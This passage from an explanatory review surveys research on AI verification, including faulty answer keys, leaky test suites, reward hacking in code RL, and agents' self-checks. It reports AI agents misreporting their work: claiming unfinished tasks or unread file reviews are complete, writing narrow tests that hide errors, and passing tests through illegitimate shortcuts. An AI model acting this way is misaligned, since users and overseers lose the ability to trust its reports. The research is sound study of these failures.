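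| How the system chose keys and scored questions | Shared wrong answers, 4 billion | Shared wrong answers, 9 billion |
|---|---|---|
| Proposer's key, scored by the main solver | 6.1% | 8.8% |
| Key confirmed by six further answers, scored by the main solver | 5.7% | 7.2% |
| Proposer's key, scored by a solver trained only on other documents | 3.0% | 3.7% |
| Confirmed key, scored by a solver trained only on other documents | 2.0% | 1.7% |

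Confirming the answer key with six further answers helped only a little, because all six came from the same model. Changing the solver that scored the questions helped more. The main solver still trained on every accepted question, and its accuracy on seven search benchmarks rose from 40.0% to 48.8% at the smaller model size and from 42.8% to 51.2% at the larger.

To find out which change mattered, Chen and colleagues replayed the same 3,000 questions with different scoring solvers. Shared wrong answers made up 5.8% and 7.3% of cases with the ordinary arrangement. A separate solver trained on the same documents did no better, at 6.4% and 8.7%. With a solver trained on other documents, the figures fell to 0.4% and 0.1%. A second model is therefore not enough if it learned from the same wrong keys. Even a solver trained on other documents may share mistakes from its original training.

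### Checks that reject correct work

A faulty check can also reject a correct answer. *K2-Horizon* (2026), a report on a family of open models from Mohamed bin Zayed University of Artificial Intelligence, describes turning research papers on machine learning theory into training tasks. A reference solution and a checking program determine which answers count as correct, and the developers estimate each task's difficulty by having another model attempt it four times. If the reference solution and the checking program shared a mistake, correct answers would fail and the task would look very hard. Testing one against the other wouldn't expose the mistake, because the two would agree. The developers also compare the reference answers with the theorem in the source paper, which could reveal it.

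In *The Verification Horizon*, the Qwen Team reports that some coding tasks only look hard. Tasks their model never solved were much more likely to have unclear instructions, or tests that didn't match the instructions. An internal model trained with such tasks filtered out did better on two benchmarks than one trained without the filter, and about the same on a third. A broken check that rejects every attempt mostly wastes computation, but one that accepts an answer containing the same mistake as the check rewards that mistake.

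Models often write such checks when they don't know the right answer. In *Veritas* (2026), the coding agent Qwen Code had to write a verifier for a protein problem. It worked out its own answer using a rule fitted to the training sequences, and its verifier then rejected the only correct candidate among seven. In *VerifierBench* (2026), GPT-6 Astra's verifier for a simulated banking task rejected all nine valid solutions because its list of permitted actions omitted a legitimate look-up. The model had tested the verifier, but never on a complete valid solution.

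Rajan (2026), in *Auditing Reward Hackability in Code RL Training Environments*, measured how often a model writes tests that reject correct code when it tries to repair a weak test suite. The tasks came from SWE-bench Verified, a collection of real software issues with known fixes. Claude Sonnet 4 wrote new tests to block patches (code changes) that passed the old tests without fixing the issue. Of the 105 new tests that gave a clear result, 65 (61.9%) rejected the correct patch. Faults found in a small sample included a wrong import path and an assertion that reversed the documented behaviour.

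A second model judged whether each new test would reject the wrong patch it targeted. Of the 61 positive verdicts that could be checked by running the test, 30 were wrong. After Rajan discarded tests that the correct patch failed, 16 of the remaining 42 verdicts were still wrong because the wrong patch also passed. Before this filtering, the second model judged 7 of 8 weak tasks to be repaired, but running the tests confirmed only one. The repair tests came from an older model and covered few tasks. In a later round, which counted a test only if the correct patch passed it and the wrong patch failed it, the method produced working tests for 290 of 324 wrong patches.

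### How many wrong patches get through

Rajan also estimated how many wrong patches existing tests accept. The answer depends on whether somebody is trying to fool the tests.

| What the audit covered | Result |
|---|---|
| 49 SWE-bench Verified tasks, attacked by Claude Sonnet 4 | 22.4% of tasks accepted a wrong patch |
| The same tasks, attacked by Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 57.8% of tasks, averaged over three runs |
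| 873 accepted patches from one agent's training data, all different from the known fix | 6.9% of patches wrong |
| 485 such patches from another agent's training data | 5.4% of patches wrong |
| 384 accepted patches from a third data set | 2.3% of patches wrong |
| 1,344 accepted patches by leading models on the DeepSWE benchmark | 0.9% of patches wrong |

In the attack results, a patch counts as wrong if it behaves differently from the correct one on any tested input, though some of those differences may be harmless. Counting only differences on inputs that the issue describes lowers the rates to 8.2% and 21.8%. In the other rows, models made the final judgement that a patch was wrong, and the 6.9% figure ranges from 6.4% to 10.5% depending on the reviewer. The first version of the audit, from June 2026, gave 28.6% instead of 22.4% because three of the 14 tasks it flagged were false alarms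 that had accepted only the correct fix.

### Training on a leaky test suite

These rates don't show how training on such tests affects a model. Zhang (2026) tested this in *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky* by training two copies of a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen coding model with GRPO for 400 steps on the same 250 short Python tasks. One copy's reward came from the original tests, about three per task, and the other's came from a hardened suite of about 105 automatically generated tests per task. Zhang registered the main analyses in advance and repeated the comparison with five random seeds.

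On 292 tasks that neither copy had trained on, the hardened suite gave an advantage of only 0.20 percentage points, with a statistical upper limit of 0.75. The original tests inflated the training reward by 8.4 points, but the share of rewarded programs that failed the extra tests rose only from 14.5% in the first quarter of training to 15.2% in the last.

Not all of these were false passes, since the hardened suite has errors too. Zhang audited all 2,821 and confirmed that 47.6% were wrong programs. In many of the others, the extra tests were at fault, for example by rejecting correct code or using invalid inputs. For two other small models, the shares were 45% and 63%.

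The models already made the same kinds of mistakes before training. Zhang sampled 16 programs per task from the untrained models and counted how many passed the original tests but failed the extra ones. These counts predicted well which tasks would produce the most false passes during training, with a rank correlation of 0.80. Repairing the tests for the 18 worst tasks would remove about half of the false passes, so developers can find much of the problem with little compute before training starts.

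Longer training didn't change the result. Zhang trained the two other models for 800 steps, in 12 runs, and the measure chosen to detect growth didn't rise clearly in any run. This is good evidence against all but slow growth in one model, but the experiment would probably have missed a rise of four points in the other.

The small effect on new tasks is weaker evidence that leaky tests are harmless. Training with either suite raised scores on those tasks by less than three points, so there was little improvement for leaky tests to reduce. On the new tasks whose original tests were leaky, the Qwen model scored 1.6 points higher after training with the hardened suite, but another model showed the reverse.

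To see whether a stronger model could screen out false passes, Zhang asked two large models to tell them from correct programs without running any code. DeepSeek-V4-Pro ranked a correct program above a false pass from a small model 89% of the time, and MiMo-v2.5-Pro did so 79% of the time, where guessing would give 50%. On their own false passes, they scored only 62% and 64%. They did no better on each other's programs, with every figure between 59% and 64%. The difficulty here seems to come more from how subtle the errors are than from who wrote them. But the experiment was too small to rule out that models are worse at judging their own work, which *Verification Mirage* found in answers about medical images.

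### When false passes grow

False passes stayed level in Zhang's experiment and multiplied in the search experiment, and the planted misreading survived training on the model's own key. Much of the difference depends on how the check treats right answers. Zhang draws on a theoretical result about the quantity

$$J = \Pr[\text{accept} \mid \text{right}] - \Pr[\text{accept} \mid \text{wrong}].$$

Training should make wrong answers rarer when $J$ is positive and more common when $J$ is negative. A leaky test suite accepts most correct programs and only some wrong ones, so $J$ is positive. For the "at most" tasks, an answer key produced by the model's own code accepts answers based on the misreading and rejects correct ones, so $J$ is close to −1.

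The results fit this only roughly. False passes declined slightly in one of Zhang's three models and stayed level in the other two. This is probably because a wrong program that always passes gets the same reward as a correct one, so GRPO favours neither when both appear in a group. In about 12% of the Qwen model's groups with at least one passing program, every passing program was a false pass, and training did reinforce those. With the planted belief, the misreading rose from 75% of answers to 83% and 88% in the weak runs. In the strong runs it fell from about 92% to 81%, but the model gave other wrong answers instead.

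The search experiment also differs from Zhang's in that its check changed during training. When an answer key was wrong, the solver learned the mistake, and its later agreement then rewarded the proposer for similar questions. Zhang's tests stayed the same however the model changed, so this feedback loop couldn't form.

A fixed test suite can become less reliable as the model being tested grows more capable. *The Verification Horizon*, by the Qwen Team, describes coding agents that can explore a whole repository and sometimes pass the tests by illegitimate shortcuts. After the team filtered tasks for quality and monitored the agents' behaviour, the rate of such passes across three versions of SWE-bench fell from 28.57% to 0.56%, and the rate of legitimate solutions rose from 40.22% to 60.53%. The team conclude that no fixed reward stays effective as models improve, and that developers must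 keep rebuilding their checks.

Zhang's models wrote short functions and had far less opportunity to look for shortcuts, so their steady rate of false passes doesn't contradict this. The Qwen Team's figures come from a combination of safeguards, so they don't show how much weak tests alone contribute. Measuring that would require applying Zhang's design, which uses the same tasks with two test suites, to a large coding agent.

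## Agents at work: how often their own checks catch their errors

Agents that work at a command line almost always check their work, but their first checks expose only about three in five wrong solutions, and the agents fix only half of those. Models sometimes write poor checks even when they can write better ones. One strong model wrote weak alarms for its programs until researchers told it that nothing else would prompt it to return, although three other models wrote weak alarms with or without that information.

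### Replaying an agent's first solution

An agent's final score doesn't show how much its checks helped, because the agent may have had the right solution before it checked anything. In *Can Terminal Agents Trust Their Own Verification?* (2026), Luo, Wei and colleagues therefore scored each agent's first complete solution as well as its last. They had ten models attempt 89 command-line tasks from the benchmark TerminalBench 2.1, three times each. One task was to finish a formal proof that a + b = b + a. The basic instructions didn't tell the agents to check their work.

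The scoring had three steps:

1. Three language models read the record of each run and located the first action after which the agent had attempted the whole task. They also judged whether the agent then checked its work, and whether its first round of checks exposed an error.
2. A computer set up a fresh copy of the task and replayed the agent's commands up to that point.
3. The benchmark's official tests, which the agent couldn't see, decided whether the solution was right.

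The replays worked 98% of the time. The judges were right between 77% and 87% of the time on 20 records with labels that people had corrected.

The agents checked their first solution in 99.5% of cases. Their checks exposed an error in 61.4% of the wrong solutions, and the agents repaired 49.4% of those, or about 30% of all the wrong solutions. When a check flagged an error, the solution was wrong 92.7% of the time.

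These rates depend on generous definitions. Listing a file to confirm that it exists counted as a check, and finding it there counted as a pass, so the 99.5% is a poor measure of how hard the agents looked for errors. An error counted as caught if the check's output showed it, even if the agent overlooked it, so in some of the failed repairs the agent may not have noticed the error. A rough draft could also count as the first complete solution. In the proof task, the model GLM-5.2 wrote a full proof and the compiler rejected it. This counts as catching an error, but the agent only had to run the compiler. Agents probably catch fewer of the errors that only a well-chosen test can expose.

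The 61.4% also excludes errors the agents caught later. Average accuracy rose 25.4 points, from 31.9% for first solutions to 57.3% for final ones. Based on each model's own rates, the rescues counted above account for only about 18 or 19 of those points, so the agents must also have repaired many wrong solutions that had passed the first round of checks.

### What a passed check is worth

Only 51.5% of the solutions that passed the agent's own first checks were correct. This figure depends on the quality of the checks and on how often first solutions are right. If $a$ is the share of first solutions that are right, $c$ the share of right solutions that pass, and $d$ the share of wrong solutions that the checks catch, then

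$$\Pr[\text{right} \mid \text{passed}] = \frac{ac}{ac + (1-a)(1-d)},$$

leaving aside the few checks that gave no usable result.

On average, 32 of 100 first solutions were right. The checks passed 90% of the right ones (29) and 39% of the 68 wrong ones (26). So about 53% of the solutions that passed were right, close to the 51.5% that Luo and colleagues got by averaging over models. If 80 of the 100 solutions had been right, the same checks would have passed 72 right ones and 8 wrong ones, and 90% of the solutions that passed would have been right.

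| Model | First solutions right | Wrong ones caught | Passed solutions that were right | Caught errors repaired | Final solutions right |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-9B | 12.0% | 69.8% | 29.8% | 23.7% | 26.6% |
| Qwen3.6-27B | 32.0% | 63.4% | 54.1% | 55.0% | 56.9% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 40.6% | 48.9% | 55.8% | 67.9% | 77.2% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 49.2% | 57.8% | 67.3% | 71.2% | 77.5% |
| GPT-5.5 | 49.2% | 49.6% | 64.2% | 75.5% | 78.7% |
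| Average of all ten | 31.9% | 61.4% | 51.5% | 49.4% | 57.3% |

Qwen3.5-9B caught a larger share of its errors than GPT-5.5 did, but the solutions it passed were correct less than half as often, because it started with far more wrong ones. It is fairer to compare the checks by how much a pass multiplies the odds that a solution is right. This factor, $c/(1-d)$, is about 3.1 for Qwen3.5-9B and 1.8 for GPT-5.5. A pass from GPT-5.5, the stronger model, was therefore weaker evidence, probably because a better solver's remaining mistakes are harder to detect, as Song and colleagues found.

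The repair rate follows the opposite trend, rising from 24% for Qwen3.5-9B to 75% for GPT-5.5. Across the ten models, it correlated with final accuracy at 0.98. But a model that can solve more tasks will usually repair more of its failures too, so the correlation doesn't show that training in repair alone would raise final accuracy.

### A teacher that takes over from the student

Luo and colleagues then tried to train a model to check its work better. A student model usually learns from a stronger teacher by imitating the teacher's complete runs, but these show only how the teacher checks its own solutions, which contain different mistakes from the student's. In the researchers' method, Student-Conditioned Verification Distillation (SCVD), the student works until it has a complete solution, right or wrong. The teacher, GLM-5.2, then takes over with the same history and machine state, checks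 the solution and repairs it if necessary. The researchers keep only the runs that end in a correct solution and train the student to imitate the teacher's part, with the student's own part as context.

While collecting these runs, the researchers also give the teacher a long instruction on how to check. Under its rules, a check must not take its expected result from the program it is checking, which would prevent a shared mistake such as "limit 9, expect 8". After a failed check, the teacher must also decide whether the solution or the check is at fault before changing the solution. The researchers remove the instruction before training, so the student learns to check this way without it.

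The comparison of SCVD with imitation of complete teacher runs used the same tasks and about 7,500 examples for each model. The software issues in SWE-bench Verified were unlike the training tasks.

| Model and benchmark | Before training | Imitating complete teacher runs | SCVD |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-9B, TerminalBench | 26.6% | 27.7% | 36.3% |
| Qwen3.5-27B, TerminalBench | 46.4% | 55.1% | 63.3% |
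| Qwen3.5-35B-A3B, TerminalBench | 38.2% | 45.3% | 49.8% |
| Qwen3.5-9B, SWE-bench Verified | 62.0% | 36.1% | 59.8% |
| Qwen3.5-27B, SWE-bench Verified | 70.5% | 64.1% | 72.7% |
| Qwen3.5-35B-A3B, SWE-bench Verified | 65.7% | 53.5% | 70.0% |

SCVD raised accuracy on TerminalBench by 9.7 to 16.9 points over the untrained models, and by 4.5 to 8.6 points over imitation of complete runs. Imitating complete runs also seriously reduced performance on SWE-bench Verified, a loss that SCVD largely avoided.

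Another experiment varied which model wrote the solutions that the teacher takes over. The student, Qwen3.5-9B, reached 33.3% when the teacher continued from the student's solutions and 29.2% when the teacher continued from its own. With solutions from two larger Qwen models, the student reached 31.5% and 31.8%, but those scores varied by several points between runs. The student's own mistakes therefore seem to make better training material than the teacher's, but it is unclear whether they are better than a related model's.

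It is also unclear how much of SCVD's advantage comes from better checking. Averaged over the three models, SCVD beat imitation of complete runs by 7.1 points, but about 4.1 of those points came from better first solutions, before any check. This is surprising because SCVD trains only on what happens after the first solution. Luo and colleagues suggest that learning to check may influence earlier decisions. A simpler explanation is that the teacher's repairs can rewrite much of the solution, so imitating them is also practice at solving. Letting the teacher take over without the checking instruction would help to distinguish the two explanations.

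### Alarms that stay silent

In these tasks, the agent is still there to act on what its checks find. By contrast, *Blind to What They Can Fix* (Cao, Deng and Kersting, 2026) studied agents that write a program, leave it to run alone, and return only when an alarm goes off. Over several rounds, each agent ran its program, examined the failures and revised the code, keeping a new version only if it did the task better. Some agents also had to write runtime checks on whatever the program's rules relied on, such as what an action costs or how fast things move.

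The researchers then froze each program and changed its environment in a way that left the task possible. They counted a program as failed if it kept less than half of its original score over ten episodes. They counted the failure as missed if the program's checks raised an alarm in fewer than half of those episodes. The table gives the results for programs written by Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. The last column gives the results for a simple rule that raises an alarm when the program's successes fall below half their usual number.

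| Task | Failures | Missed by the program's own checks | Missed by the simple rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| Seaquest, an arcade game about rescuing divers | 168 | 52% | 7% |
| Kangaroo, another arcade game | 22 | 55% | 9% |
| Adding and removing servers as demand changes | 25 | 64% | 8% |
| AppWorld, a daily report compiled from several apps | 28 | 89% | not possible |
| Craftax, a survival game | 8 | 0% | 25% |

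A check can be correct and still miss a failure, as happened in one Seaquest program. The program checked that the number of divers on board rose by one whenever the submarine reached a diver. The researchers changed the game so that divers swam away from the submarine. The submarine never reached another diver, so there was nothing to check, and rescues fell to zero without an alarm.

The simple rule had 20 normal runs for comparison, which the programs' own checks lacked. It also works only where a program can observe its own success, and an AppWorld program can't tell whether its report is right. The percentages could have been very different with another set of changes, because five of the changes caused 187 of the 295 Seaquest failures in the whole study.

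When the researchers called Codex back without telling it what had changed, it repaired most of the failures that no check had flagged. It fixed 69 of 77 in Seaquest, all 37 in the server task and all 55 in AppWorld, including failures in programs that had no checks. These rates are far higher than the 49.4% that Luo and colleagues measured, but Codex had an easier job because its programs had worked until one thing changed, whereas many of the command-line agents had never had a working solution.

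The two studies therefore differ on which skill is the bottleneck. Cao and colleagues replayed ten-day deployments in which the environment changed before the fourth day and the program failed. In Seaquest, the program achieved 35% of its normal value if the agent was never called, 46% if the program's own checks called it, and 86% if it was called on the day of the change. Replacing Codex with a perfect repairer while keeping the program's own checks added only one percentage point.

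### Skill and purpose

Cao and colleagues next added a paragraph to the instructions, telling the agent that only a broken check would call it back. With new programs, Codex's misses fell from 69% to 6% in Seaquest and from 95% to 0% in AppWorld. They had predicted that the misses would persist.

All 16 of the new Seaquest programs checked that rescues kept happening within a time limit, which none of the programs written under the old instructions did. Without this check, the new programs would have missed 70% of the failures. In AppWorld, Codex worked around the missing feedback by comparing the answers to independent requests. The new checks raised an alarm in only 10% of unchanged Seaquest episodes and on no unchanged AppWorld day.

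Codex thus already had the skill to write good alarms. The original instructions had focused it on how the game worked, and the improvement rounds selected programs only by their scores, so nothing encouraged it to consider whether its checks would detect a failure. "Purpose" here means knowing what a check is for and doesn't imply that the model has a motive. More checks were no substitute for knowing their purpose. When the researchers told Codex to record every kind of object and the range of every number, its monitors missed nothing but raised alarms in 99.8% of unchanged episodes.

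Even with the added paragraph explaining the purpose, three open models still missed most failures (84% for Qwen3.8-27B, 87% for Mistral Medium 3.5 and 100% for Gemma 4 31B). Yet in AppWorld, the Mistral and Gemma models could repair most of the failures that their checks had missed. Fixing a failure that has already happened is apparently easier than designing a check for one that hasn't. These models may need training that rewards checks for catching failures and penalises false alarms. Cao and colleagues didn't test such a reward, or even a version of their improvement rounds that kept programs based on the quality of their checks.

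### Lenient checks in research

Research agents face a harder version of the problem, because an open question has no official tests. For *Into the Unknown*, Lee, Kim and colleagues (2026) asked nine agents to write a follow-up paper in each of 15 directions, nearly all of which came from scientists at US national laboratories. The agents had no time limit, and the researchers restarted them up to five times to review and improve their work. None of the 135 submissions met all the scientists' conditions, and 114 failed an integrity check. In 68, the agent claimed to have done work that it hadn't.

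The researchers read the records of 64 randomly chosen submissions and found lenient self-verification in 58, meaning that the agent treated a limited check as proof that it had met a broader requirement, or accepted a result despite contrary evidence. In 34 submissions, the agent recognised an unmet requirement but, instead of fixing it, reported the shortfall or went ahead with a weaker solution.

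In one case, Claude Fable 5 planned to test four methods at two settings, but its launch program included them at only one. The agent then wrote a checker that took its list of expected runs from the launch program. The checker reported 41 of 41 runs complete, and the agent relied on that result in later reviews, although four planned runs had never started. Both programs ran as coded, but they shared a mistake that a checker based on the original plan would have exposed.

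The 58 of 64 can't be compared with the miss rates above, because a long run counted if it had a single lenient check, and the figure doesn't show how many errors the agents' other checks caught. The integrity results may also be biased, because GPT-6 Astra graded every submission, including its own. Its submissions passed the integrity check 11 times out of 15, while no other agent's passed more than six times. Astra may be more careful, but a judge can also overlook errors that it would make itself.

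### Overselling as an impression

In April 2026, AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt reported in Redwood Research's *Current AIs seem pretty misaligned to me* that agents often left difficult tasks unfinished, claimed to have finished them, and played down problems. Greenblatt was drawing on experience mainly with Claude Opus 4.5 and 4.6. This behavior was most common on work that a program couldn't easily check.

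With less confidence, Greenblatt added that agents seemed reluctant to run tests that might reveal a flaw in their work. They avoided end-to-end tests and preferred narrow ones that they could expect to pass. Opus 4.5, for example, had to convert a program to a different way of handling simultaneous tasks. It added new functions but left the program using the old ones, so the existing tests passed without running the new code. The model had not done the conversion, and it admitted this only when Greenblatt asked directly.

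In another example, an agent displayed a sample from a data set without mentioning that the questions gave away part of the answer, but identified the flaw as soon as Greenblatt asked whether there were any issues. Like Codex with its alarms, the agent could find the problem but didn't look for it until prompted. Adding a second agent as a reviewer helped, but the reviewer sometimes overrated the work because the first agent's write-up was misleading.

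Greenblatt attributes these problems to training that rewards work for looking successful when the grader can't easily tell whether it is. He acknowledges that he used agents in unusual ways, on very hard tasks and with little supervision, and that unwillingness is hard to tell from inability. He gives a 70% chance that the specific problems would be greatly reduced within a year, but expects similar ones to persist where even experts struggle to judge the work.

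In the discussion that followed *Current AIs seem pretty misaligned to me*, an employee of an AI company accepted that the behaviour was more common than they had thought, but attributed it to learned habits rather than strategy and said that models generally admit mistakes when asked. Greenblatt agreed with much of this but was unsure whether certain OpenAI models cover up cheating. Another commenter reported that Opus 4.7, released a few days after the essay, was better at completing whole tasks. The difference between habit and strategy matters for training. If a model merely fails to volunteer its errors, a direct question or a reward for honesty, as in confession training, may get it to report them. A model that hid errors on purpose could also write its tests to hide them.

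### Overselling as a measurement

These are all impressions, but later studies measured parts of the argument. In *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents*, Smyth, Mantilla-Ramos and colleagues (2026) gave twelve models five jobs that involved reviewing a set of files. They counted a file as covered if the agent had seen even one line unique to it. In 67.9% of 1,140 runs, the agent left at least one file entirely unread. In 52.8% of those incomplete reviews, the agent explicitly claimed to have covered everything, and in another 27.5% it didn't mention the gap.

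The researchers had also planted defects in the files. Agents reported 83.2% of the defects when they had read all the relevant lines and 1.8% when they hadn't. So agents missed most defects because they hadn't read the relevant lines, rather than because they misunderstood them. Agents that falsely claimed a complete review missed 58.2% of the defects, compared with 32.4% for agents that had covered every file. Agents that admitted their review was incomplete missed even more, 76.8%, though the admission did warn the user.

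Smyth and colleagues designed the tasks to require thoroughness, after finding that simpler collections of files didn't reliably produce the behaviour. Their rates therefore apply to demanding reviews and not to agents' work in general.

Yang, He and colleagues (2026) found a lower rate in ordinary use. In *Characterizing and Detecting Unfaithful Work Reports by Coding Agents*, they compared 435 reports from real programming sessions with records of what the agents had done, and 37.2% of the reports contained at least one false or unsupported claim. In one session, an agent reported that it had fixed some missing database tables, but its code discarded every command that would have created them. The user discovered this by restarting the server.

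Yang and colleagues also had GPT-6 Astra compare the reports with the records. With a guide to the common kinds of false claim, it scored 93.1% on a measure that balances missed problems against false alarms. It scored about 13 points lower when asked only to find unfaithful claims. A model can therefore detect most false reports if it has the records and a guide to what to look for, but this test used other agents' reports, not the model's own.

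Both studies support Greenblatt's claim that agents oversell their work. Neither compared easy-to-check work with hard-to-check work, so the claim that overselling is worse when work is hard to check still rests on experience. Neither study measured agents' reluctance to look for flaws, either. Luo and colleagues' finding that agents check 99.5% of their solutions doesn't rule out such reluctance, because that figure includes the narrow checks that Greenblatt complains about.

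The proposed cause is also uncertain. According to Smyth and colleagues, OpenAI attributed false claims by its earlier model o3 to graders that rewarded attempts that looked successful. The company then trained on impossible tasks and rewarded the model for admitting failure. The later GPT-5.6 models still claimed a complete review in 48.4% of their incomplete runs. Without a version of those models that lacked the extra training, we can't tell whether the training lowered that rate.
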